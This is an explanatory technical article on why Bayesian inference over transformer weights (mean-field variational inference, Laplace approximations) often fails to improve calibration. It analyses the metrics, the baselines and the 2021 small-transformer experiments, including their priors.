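# Why Bayesian inference over transformer weights often fails to improve calibration and predictive uncertainty

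## What Bayesian inference over weights promises, and how success is measured

Bayesian deep learning treats a neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, as uncertain quantities. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that fits the training data. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over settings and predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from it. Researchers hope this will produce probabilities that people can rely on. Answers given 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time, and confidence should drop on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the goal as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know".

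Mean-field variational inference and the Laplace approximation are the two ways of getting a distribution over weights that need the least compute. On transformers, both have often done no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse. Experiments on small transformers in 2021 already found that inference over the weights did not beat ordinary training. To judge the explanations for this, we need to know what the methods compute and how improvement is measured.

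### From one network to an average over many

Here *w* denotes all the weights of a network, and *D* denotes the training data, a set of inputs *x* with labels *y*. A classifier turns an input into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives the class probabilities p(y | x, w). Maximum-likelihood training (MLE) looks for the *w* that makes the training labels most probable. If the modeller also chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data are seen, training can instead maximise p(D | w) p(w), which gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that a Gaussian prior centred on zero amounts to weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. Most "ordinary" training is therefore already MAP training,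 which, like MLE, returns a single *w*.

The Bayesian alternative starts from the same two ingredients and keeps the whole distribution, the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict, it averages over that distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s)

where w_1 to w_S are samples from the posterior. Nobody can compute p(D), the integral of the numerator over every possible setting of the weights, for a network of useful size. Every practical method therefore puts some simpler distribution q(w) in the posterior's place.

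Averaging the predictions of sampled networks should lower confidence where it is undeserved. Suppose three networks all fit the training data well. On an input close to the data they give the same class 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, and the average is 0.96. On an input unlike the training data they give that class 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10, because the data didn't determine their predictions there, and the average is 0.54. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) make this case for Bayesian methods in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, arguing that explanations that agree on the training data will disagree away from it. But if all the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way, their average is as overconfident as any one of them.

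The usual penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. This function is convex, so the penalty of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average penalty of the networks that went into it. If a Bayesian average scores worse than the single trained network, then the sampled networks must on average score worse than that network, and the averaging cannot be the cause. "Underfitting" in the Bayesian sense means that networks drawn from q(w) fit the training data less well than the point estimate does.

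Uncertainty about the weights is only one part of predictive uncertainty. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which model explains the data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data. Predictive uncertainty combines the two, and more data reduces only the epistemic part. Gal et al. trained networks on between 10 and 10,000 points generated from the line y = 2x + 8 with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. As the number of points increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell steadily, the estimate of the noise settled towards its true value of 1, and the total levelled off instead of going to zero.

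In classification, the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is easy to miss because both affect the same predicted probability. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5. More data would resolve the disagreement in the first case but not the uncertainty in the second. Much of the uncertainty about the next word in a text is of the second kind, since several words could properly follow, and no distribution over weights can remove it.

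### Two cheap ways to approximate the posterior

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It fixes a simple family of distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness; this quantity is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The posterior contains the unknown p(D), but that term does not depend on q and drops out of the search:

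KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) = ln p(D) − ELBO

ELBO = E_q( ln p(D | w) ) − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The divergence on the left is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D), the log evidence. The first term of the ELBO is higher when weights sampled from q fit the training data, which favours narrow distributions around good weights. The second term penalises q for departing from the prior, which favours wide distributions.

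The family matters a great deal. A Gaussian over a million weights has a covariance matrix with a million million entries. The mean-field assumption keeps only the diagonal, so each weight gets its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and varies independently of the rest. If the prior is a Gaussian of standard deviation s centred on zero, the second term of the ELBO then splits into a separate charge for each weight,

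ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2,

which is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = s. Every weight pays for moving away from the prior or for becoming more certain than it.

Blundell and colleagues gave the standard training procedure for this family, Bayes by Backprop. One step of it runs as follows.

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for each weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), so that σ stays positive whatever value the trainable number ρ takes.
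3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data and compute ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of minus the ELBO.
4. Backpropagate as usual to get the gradient with respect to w. Apart from terms that come directly from q, this is the gradient for μ, and multiplying it by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)) gives the gradient for ρ.
5. Take a gradient step on μ and ρ.

The second step works because all the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so derivatives pass straight through the sampling. When the data come in M batches, each batch carries 1/M of the penalty from the prior, or some other share, as long as the shares add up to the whole penalty. The method needs two trainable numbers per weight. Blundell and colleagues reported results comparable to dropout, a standard regularisation method, on the MNIST handwritten digits. This modest result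 was enough to start a literature. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) objected almost at once, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, that such methods double the number of parameters and converge more slowly without improving on existing techniques.

The Laplace approximation skips the special training. It takes a network that someone has already trained to a MAP estimate w*, and asks how sharply the loss rises around it. Let L(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w). At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only

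L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L(w)), and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. So the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give the derivation in this form. With a single weight the meaning is plain: a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 10. Where the data constrain a weight, the Gaussian is tight. Where the loss is nearly flat, it is enormous.

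Real training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and then H may have negative eigenvalues and define no Gaussian at all. The usual remedy is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN),

H ≈ Σ_n J_nᵀ Λ_n J_n + τI

Here J_n holds the derivatives of the logits for training example n with respect to the weights, Λ_n is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, and τ is the precision (one over the variance) of the Gaussian prior. For the ordinary classification loss, this sum is always positive definite. It leaves out the network's second derivatives, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights near w*.

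The GGN is still far too large to store for a big model, so some implementations keep only its diagonal. Others use a Kronecker factorisation, which writes each layer's block as a product of two much smaller matrices. Last-layer Laplace reduces storage the most by freezing everything except the final weight matrix. The logits are linear in these final weights, so their GGN equals the true Hessian. Seligmann and colleagues include only this variant in their comparison, citing earlier evidence that it gives the best balance of performance and calibration.

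There are two ways to get predictions from the Gaussian. The first is to sample weights and run the full network with each sample, which Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) identify as a main burden of the method in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. The second, linearised Laplace, replaces the network with its first-order expansion around w*, so that a Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over logits in closed form. The choice between them can matter more than the curvature. Weber and colleagues demonstrate their software on a toy sine-wave regression. With full curvature and separate tuning for each kind of prediction, the negative log-likelihood there is 0.51 when linearised and 3.44 when sampled (lower is better).

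### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence by a vector. In an attention layer, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, mixes their results. A feed-forward layer then applies two more matrices, with a nonlinear function between them, to each token separately. Each layer adds its result to its input. Layer normalisation, which sits before or after these layers, rescales every token's vector to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and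 shift. After the last layer, one more matrix produces the logits. The attention weights are not part of *w*, because the model computes them afresh for every input. The query, key, value, output and feed-forward matrices stay fixed after training, and weight-space inference puts a distribution over some or all of them.

### Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the most probable class is correct. It otherwise ignores the predicted probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p(true label), the penalty described above. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score in expectation. For that reason, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use it as both a training loss and an evaluation metric in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep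 Ensembles*.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the following version standard. Call the probability of the predicted class the confidence, sort the n test predictions into M equal-width bins by confidence, and compute

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within bin B_m. Seligmann and colleagues also report the sum without the absolute value signs, so that a negative result points to overconfidence and a positive one to underconfidence.

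Suppose a model answers ten test questions, each with two possible answers. On five of them it assigns probability 0.95 to its preferred answer and is right four times. On the other five it assigns 0.60 and is right three times. Its accuracy is 0.7. The upper bin has a gap of 0.15 between confidence (0.95) and accuracy (0.80), and the lower bin has no gap, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 and the signed version is −0.075. The NLL is 0.657, and nearly half of it is due to the single confident mistake, whose loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. If the model had assigned 0.80 on the first five questions, the ECE would be zero and the NLL 0.587, with the same accuracy.

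A low ECE by itself proves little. A model that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has an ECE close to zero, because its confidence is always 0.1 and it is correct about 10% of the time. Its NLL is ln 10 ≈ 2.303. A second model is correct 90% of the time, gives its chosen class a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other nine. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, but its NLL is much better, at about 0.57.

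An approximate posterior that is too wide produces weight samples that have lost part of what the network learned, and their averaged predictions drift towards a uniform distribution. If a table reports only calibration error, this could look like progress. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and the size of the test set, so small differences may not be meaningful. Any claim of improved uncertainty therefore needs accuracy and NLL results alongside ECE.

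### What a Bayesian method has to beat

The plain MLE or MAP network is the obvious baseline, but it is often too easy to beat. Guo and colleagues found that networks in 2017 typically had an ECE of 4 to 10 percentage points, mostly because they were overconfident. They attribute this partly to the loss, since a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

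Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 softens the probabilities, and as T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy doesn't either. If we fit T on the same ten questions above, for illustration only, the best value is about 2.06. It lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 and that of 0.60 to 0.55. The NLL falls from 0.657 to 0.589 and the ECE from 0.075 to 0.029. The second group, which had no calibration error before, now has a little, because the same T applies to every input.

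Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 161-layer one on ImageNet from 6.3% to 2.0%. On the Reuters news dataset, where the ECE was already only 0.85%, it rose slightly to 0.91%. None of their models was a transformer, so these figures don't show how much miscalibration there is to correct in a modern language model.

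The temperature T is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is convex in 1/T, with a unique minimum whenever the held-out set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the best T goes to zero and the model becomes more confident without limit, which is a risk with small held-out sets. They also cite earlier work showing that language models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning undoes this. How much a Bayesian method could improve calibration therefore depends on the stage of training at which it is applied.

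A fair comparison between a Bayesian method and an MLE network should account for temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to remove differences in models' overall confidence, which can hide the trends of interest. Such differences can also confound evaluations of Bayesian methods. A method that beats an unscaled MLE network on ECE may only have lowered confidence on all inputs, which temperature scaling does by fitting a single number with very little compute. The distinctive promise of averaging over weights is to lower confidence on the inputs that warrant it. Scaling the MLE network before the comparison, or evaluating on data that differ from the training set, tests for this.

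Deep ensembles are the compute-intensive baseline. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, on the full training set, with different random starting weights and a different order of the data, and average their probabilities. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one setting of the weights is the true one and averages over settings only until the data reveal which. An ensemble combines models, which can help even when none of them is true. Seligmann and colleagues instead interpret an ensemble as a crude posterior made of a few isolated points. On either interpretation, each member is a fully trained network, so it avoids the loss of fit that a badly chosen q(w) causes. Training five networks and storing five sets of weights is difficult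 for a large language model.

Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero on each training pass and is ordinarily switched off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately maximises an ELBO for a q(w) whose samples are the weight matrices with random columns set to zero. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves dropout on at test time, runs the same input through the network T times (here a count, not a temperature) and averages the outputs. It works with any network already trained with dropout and needs no extra parameters.

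Using dropout this way may not count as Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, but the dropout rate is often chosen by the user. When the rate isn't tuned on the data, they found it more plausible to regard dropout as another kind of ensemble. Concrete dropout answers part of this objection by learning the rate. Gal and colleagues replace the on-off choice for each unit with a smooth random number that is almost always near 0 or 1, so that gradients can reach the rate. They also keep a term of the ELBO that pushes the rate towards one half when there are few data. On their straight-line data, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.

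## Small transformers trained from scratch: the 2021 experiments

By early 2021, two groups had put distributions over the weights of transformers and reported good results. Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Layers*, described a software library whose layers can store a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. To show that it scaled, they converted an English–French translation transformer with 2.8 billion parameters. Putting distributions over the weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices raised the parameter count above five billion, and they trained it on up to 512 of Google's TPU cores. They reported that models of this size reached state-of-the-art perplexity with a higher predictive variance. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better.) The only perplexity they gave was 23.1, for a Bayesian transformer that matched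 the best existing result on a separate language-modelling benchmark. A higher variance need not mean better uncertainty estimates, because variance can be high on every input, including those the model predicts correctly.

In *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with six blocks of width 512 on 34 million words of transcribed conversation, and used it to re-rank a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts. They fitted mean-field Gaussians to the weights of one part of the network at a time. Treating the first block's feed-forward layer as uncertain lowered perplexity from the ordinary transformer's 41.50 to 40.65, and significantly reduced word error rates on five of seven test sets. Perplexity then rose with each higher block they included, to 41.11 with two uncertain blocks, 42.45 with three, 47.54 with four,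 54.19 with five and 74.50 with all six.

Xue and colleagues suggest that the higher blocks need more deterministic weights. The number of uncertain weights may also matter. Each feed-forward layer has about 4.2 million of them, and the ELBO penalized every one for having a posterior narrower than the prior, whose variance was 1. Xue and colleagues tested with the posterior means alone, so averaging over bad samples cannot explain the figure of 74.50. Training under noise had made the means themselves worse. Because the experiments never averaged predictions over the posterior, they provide little evidence about calibration.

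### The design of the study

Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, did not count the attempts by Tran and colleagues or Xue and colleagues as successes. They objected that Tran and colleagues gave no quantitative results, which is nearly right. They also objected that Xue and colleagues centred the prior on the weights of a trained transformer, so the data had already influenced it. Both groups had applied Bayesian inference to only some of the layers. Cinquin and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch with a distribution over every weight, and tested whether this improved on ordinary training.

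Cinquin and colleagues presented the experiments as a poster at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop. *The Bayesian Transformer* (2021), Cinquin's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, describes them at greater length and adds several more.

Two of the four tasks used synthetic series, for which the true process is known. In the first, the next value depends only on the current one:

X_{t+1} = Σ_i 0.2 cos(0.4π i X_t + 1/(i+1)) + √0.5 ε

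In the second, it depends on the last five values:

X_{t+1} = Σ_i Σ_j 0.5 cos(0.8π j X_{t−i}) + √0.1 ε

Here i and j run from 0 to 4, and ε is standard normal noise. Each series supplied 800 training sequences of 24 values, and the transformer had to output a mean and a standard deviation for each next value. The third task was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. It used about 205,000 training tokens of English. The fourth was MNIST, with 48,000 training images.

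The networks were very small. Those for the series and for tagging each had one block and one attention head, with widths of 64 and 32 respectively. The vision transformer for MNIST, which cuts each image into patches and treats them as tokens, had two blocks, one head and a width of 32. It had about 27,000 weights if its feed-forward layers were the usual four times that width. Each prediction was an average over 30 posterior samples for the series and 10 for the other tasks.

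Cinquin and colleagues compared variational inference with two baselines, a single MLE network and an ensemble of 30. They tried five families of distribution for each weight: Gaussian, Laplace (the double-exponential distribution, not the Laplace approximation), logistic, Cauchy and Student's t. The last four have heavier tails than the Gaussian, but all five variational posteriors treat the weights as independent. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that weight-space inference fails "regardless of the approximate posterior", but their variational experiments varied only the shape of each weight's distribution and did not include a posterior with correlations between weights.

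The experiments also included two forms of linearised Laplace. One covered all the weights but kept only the diagonal of the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix. The other used the full GGN for the last layer and left the remaining weights fixed. The final method was concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates.

### Results with every weight uncertain

| Task and metric | MLE | Ensemble of 30 | Gaussian VI | Laplace, all weights | Laplace, last layer | Concrete dropout |
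|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1, log-likelihood | −26.21 | −26.01 | −27.23 | −26.28 | −26.22 | −25.77 |
| Series 2, log-likelihood | −26.57 | −28.59 | −35.43 | −32.92 | −32.47 | −27.11 |
| Tagging, log-likelihood | −3.71 | −4.24 | −17.86 | −4.54 | −4.54 | −8.20 |
| Tagging, accuracy | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.871 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Tagging, ECE | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
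| MNIST, log-likelihood | −0.074 | −0.113 | −3.18 | −0.088 | −0.090 | −0.064 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.101 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| MNIST, ECE | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

Higher log-likelihood is better, and the values are comparable only within a row. The MNIST score is for one image, and the series score appears to be a total over the 24 steps. The tagging score is probably a total for a whole sentence, because an average loss of 3.7 per word would be hard to reconcile with 97% accuracy. Cinquin padded short sentences to 40 tokens and gave the padding the existing catch-all tag X. If the scores include those positions, they make every method look better, because padding is trivial to label.

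Gaussian VI did worse than both baselines in every row of the table, and the other four families did no better overall. On tagging, Gaussian VI mislabelled 13% of the tokens, against 3% for MLE. The sampled networks must have been poor, since averaging their predictions cannot make the log-likelihood worse than their average log-likelihood. Linearised Laplace came much closer to the baselines but had worse fit and calibration than MLE on all four tasks.

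The workshop paper illustrates the failure of VI with one sequence from the first series, on which the squared error was 9.58 for VI and 0.66 for MLE. The thesis labels the same plot as the logistic family and reports an error of 4.95 for Gaussian VI. Neither VI error is typical. Over the whole test set, the logistic family had an error of 1.18 and MLE 1.00, so VI with the logistic family did only modestly worse than MLE on this series.

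### Chance accuracy on MNIST

The study's most extreme result is on MNIST, where Gaussian VI had an accuracy of 0.101 and a log-likelihood of −3.18. Ignoring the images and giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would have given about the same accuracy and a higher log-likelihood, −ln 10 = −2.30. The ECE of Gaussian VI, 0.097, seems only mediocre by comparison. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was at most about 0.2 here.

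Two explanations are possible. The best available mean-field posterior may really be this bad, or the training may have failed to find it.

The ELBO itself can favour a useless network, as *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) describes for networks trained on only 500 MNIST images. The lower-layer weights could all stay at the prior, where they incur no penalty, while the top layer makes the predictions uniform. Such a network would have a log-likelihood of −2.30.

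A rough calculation suggests that even this degenerate solution would have had a higher ELBO than the one Cinquin and colleagues obtained. If the training images scored about as badly as the test images, moving from −3.18 to −2.30 would gain 0.88 nats (units of natural logarithm) for each of 48,000 images, or about 42,000 nats. To make the predictions nearly uniform, it should be enough to shrink a final matrix of 32 by 10 weights to near zero. Centring each weight's posterior on zero, with a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, adds ln 100 − 1/2, or about 4.1 nats, to the ELBO's KL penalty, which comes to about 1,300 nats for all 320 weights. Unless the implementation made the penalty far too strong, the optimiser stopped well short of the best mean-field posterior.

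The F1 scores also suggest that training broke down. For each digit, F1 combines the share of that digit's images that the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that digit that are correct. Averaged over the ten digits, the Laplace, logistic and Student families each scored 0.017, about what a classifier gets by assigning the same digit to every image.

Other networks trained by VI have learned MNIST without trouble. In *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (2019), LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, reached 99% accuracy, comparable to ordinary training. That success does not necessarily carry over to transformers. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) later trained a vision transformer of 1.8 million parameters from scratch on CIFAR-10,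 a set of small photographs in ten classes. It used IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for each weight with about as much compute as ordinary training. Averaging four weight samples gave an accuracy of 79.3%, against 79.9% for the single network at the posterior means, and reduced the ECE from 6.9% to 1.2%. So a mean-field posterior over a small transformer can work, but here it offered little beyond temperature scaling, which reduced the mean network's ECE to 1.1% and gave a better NLL than the four samples (0.58 against 0.61).

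Variational training was already known to be sensitive to its setup. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) shows that a poor initialization can keep the method from reaching a good solution even on a simple problem. In *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a Bayesian LeNet converged only with a KL penalty reduced a hundredfold and carefully chosen initial widths. Cinquin also chose the initial widths carefully, starting the scale of each weight near 0.0009, and found that such low values greatly improved convergence, but he did not reweight the KL penalty. The MNIST results are therefore good evidence that this training setup failed on this network, but only weak evidence about mean-field posteriors in general. The tagging and series results are more informative because VI did learn something on those tasks and still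 fell short.

### Fewer uncertain weights

Cinquin and colleagues also restricted VI to the first attention layer and kept all other weights deterministic. The accuracy of Gaussian VI rose from 0.101 to 0.959 on MNIST and from 0.871 to 0.959 on tagging, where the log-likelihood also improved from −17.86 to −4.38. Performance on both tasks was still worse than with MLE, as was calibration, with an ECE of 0.034 on tagging and 0.041 on MNIST. Xue and colleagues similarly found that performance got worse as they made more blocks Bayesian, one at a time.

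On the first series, this restricted version slightly beat MLE, with a log-likelihood of −26.17 against −26.21, but it lost clearly on the second, at −30.50 against −26.57. The thesis includes three more series, and the five results together show a pattern that neither text mentions. Restricted VI beat MLE by less than 0.1 on each of the three series in which the next value depends only on the current one, and lost by 3.5 and 3.9 on the two in which it depends on a window of earlier values. A transformer can handle the first kind with hardly any attention to earlier positions, because each layer adds its result to its input and so passes the current value along. Noise in the attention layer therefore does little harm on those series, but it hurt the predictions on the second kind, which require attention to work properly. If this reading is right, the small wins came from tasks that barely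 used the uncertain weights.

Concrete dropout is the main exception to the overall pattern. It had the best log-likelihood in the table on the first series and on MNIST, where it also improved slightly on MLE in accuracy and ECE. On tagging, its ECE was almost the same as MLE's, but its log-likelihood was much worse, −8.20 against −3.71, which suggests several confident mistakes. When Cinquin applied it to the attention layer alone, the tagging log-likelihood rose to −4.20, and the ECE fell to 0.024 on tagging and 0.019 on MNIST, the lowest of any method in the thesis on each task.

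Concrete dropout is also a variational method, since its training maximises an ELBO, whether or not dropout counts as Bayesian. Its success means that the failure in these experiments was specific to giving every weight its own independent noise with a learned width. Dropout removes whole units at once and adds only one trainable number per dropout layer, so much less can go wrong in optimisation. Cinquin and colleagues also got competitive results when they put distributions on the attention weights instead of the parameters.

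### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

In the thesis, Cinquin also tested whether the models become less confident on inputs that warrant less confidence. He measured how well the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, separated two kinds of input. He reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

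For tagging, he wrote 30 short sentences, 19 of them with words whose part of speech is ambiguous, such as "Time flies like a fish". Gaussian VI was among the worst methods by log-likelihood, but it best separated the ambiguous sentences from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.816. Linearised Laplace scored 0.718, MLE 0.622 and concrete dropout 0.591. This is the most favourable result for weight-space inference in either text, but a handful of the 30 sentences could account for the gap. Gaussian VI also lost its advantage when only the attention layer was uncertain (0.591), although that model was much better at tagging.

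The image test was larger and gave the opposite result. Cinquin mixed the MNIST test digits with deliberately ambiguous digits and, separately, with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | AUROC, ambiguous digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.823 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.848 | 0.923 |
| Gaussian VI, all weights | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Gaussian VI, first attention layer | 0.758 | 0.825 |
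| Laplace, all weights | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.832 | 0.835 |

Full VI scored at chance because it failed to learn the digits. The Laplace scores matter more, because that network was 97% accurate and its distribution over weights still didn't help it recognise clothing as unfamiliar. Only the ensemble beat MLE in both comparisons.

### How much room there was to improve

The MLE networks had little miscalibration to remove. Their ECE was 2.2% on MNIST and 3.0% on tagging, below the 4 to 10% that Guo and colleagues found typical of larger networks in 2017. On the first series, MLE also had almost no room to improve in accuracy. Its squared error was 0.996, and a perfect model would score 1.0, twice the noise variance, because the metric compares a random draw from the model with the actual next value.

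The second series left more room to improve on MLE, which had a squared error of 1.17. Noise accounts for only 0.2 of that, and the unpredictable opening values of each sequence account for some more. Gaussian VI scored 2.95 and linearised Laplace 1.99. A lack of room to improve may explain why the Bayesian methods didn't beat MLE on the first series, but it cannot explain why they did so much worse than MLE on the second.

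The ensemble's scores raise doubts about the MLE baseline. On MNIST the ensemble was more accurate than the single network but had a worse ECE, 0.033 against 0.022. Averaging networks that are already well calibrated can make the result underconfident, which may have happened here. The ensemble's log-likelihood was also worse, −0.113 against −0.074. Averaging predictions cannot push the log-likelihood below the members' average, so the average member must have scored −0.113 or lower. Either the single MLE network was a lucky run or the ensemble members were trained less well. The same argument applies to tagging, where the average member must have scored −4.24 or lower and the single network scored −3.71.

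The published error bars for the MLE network are exactly zero, so the error bars seem to reflect repeated sampling from one trained posterior rather than repeated training. On MNIST, linearised Laplace trailed the single MLE network by 0.014 in log-likelihood, while the average ensemble member trailed it by at least 0.039. Laplace might therefore have beaten a typical MLE network. The collapse of VI is far too large for the choice of random seed to explain, but a different seed could change the ranking of the methods that scored close to MLE.

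### Where Laplace lost ground

The three Laplace variants in the thesis put uncertainty on very different sets of weights, but their scores on tagging are nearly identical. The log-likelihood was −4.5388 with a diagonal covariance over all the weights, and −4.5391 with a full covariance over either the last layer alone or the attention layer alone. The ECE was 0.0481 for all three. If the distribution over weights had caused the shortfall against MLE, changing which weights were treated as uncertain should have visibly changed the scores. The more likely cause is the point estimate at the centre of the Gaussian, which all three variants share.

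In Cinquin's thesis, the Laplace method started from a MAP estimate rather than the MLE baseline. The MAP network was trained with the same optimiser as the baseline, but with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Linearised Laplace centres its predictions on the MAP network's logits, so its accuracy should stay close to that network's. All three Laplace variants reached about 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the MLE network.

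The second series shows the same pattern with a larger gap. The three Laplace variants scored between −32.9 and −32.5, and MLE scored −26.6. On tagging, a lucky MLE run could explain part of the gap, given how the ensemble scored. Luck is a weaker explanation on the second series, because even the ensemble, at −28.6, was well ahead of every Laplace variant. The Gaussian prior is therefore a likely cause there, since it can pull the trained weights away from a good fit before any curvature is computed or sample drawn. The tables have no column for the MAP network alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

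## Whether better priors repair the failure

A Gaussian prior centred on zero is used mostly because it keeps the algebra simple and corresponds to weight decay, not because the weights of good transformers resemble independent draws from a single Gaussian. If the prior is badly wrong, the exact posterior may also predict badly, and better inference would not help. Cinquin and colleagues concluded that the prior was "at least partially at fault" in their experiments, after trying to find a better one in the weights of trained transformers.

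### The weights of 900 trained transformers

Researchers trained 900 transformers by maximum likelihood with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each with its own random starting weights and data order. They then examined the distribution of the trained weights in each layer, hoping to use it to choose a sensible prior.

The weights in most layers formed a single peak. Some embedding and projection layers had two or three smaller peaks, and the projection layer on the tagging task had two that were symmetric about zero. To measure the tails, Cinquin and colleagues fitted a Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails when its degrees-of-freedom parameter is low and approaches a Gaussian when it is high. The last layer tended to have lighter tails, but no other pattern held across the datasets. For instance, a Gaussian fitted the query matrix weights well on tagging and MNIST, but the heavier-tailed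 Laplace distribution fitted better on the synthetic series. They found no single better prior, so they picked one for each layer and each dataset.

Covariances between weights were small. On tagging and the series they were about as large as independent Gaussian draws would produce by chance, and on MNIST they were slightly larger. This supports an independent prior less than it seems to, because two weights can depend strongly on each other in every trained network and still have a covariance near zero over all runs, if the dependence is positive in half the runs and negative in the other half.

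Priors chosen this way also depend on the data, since they come from networks trained on the same tasks. Cinquin and colleagues had objected to Xue and colleagues' prior on similar grounds, although their own priors took less from the trained networks, using only a shape and a width for each layer and not the individual trained values.

### What the matched priors gained

Cinquin and colleagues report the gains from the new priors as percentages relative to the Gaussian priors, and describe them as improvements in likelihood. For Gaussian variational inference (VI), the gains were 1.40% and 2.85% on the two series, 0.12% on tagging and 26.95% on MNIST. The paper does not give the resulting scores, but one can calculate them by applying the percentages to the original log-likelihoods.

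| Task | Gaussian VI, original prior | Gaussian VI, matched prior (calculated) | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | −27.23 | −26.85 | −26.21 |
| Series 2 | −35.43 | −34.42 | −26.57 |
| Tagging | −17.86 | −17.84 | −3.71 |
| MNIST | −3.18 | −2.32 | −0.074 |

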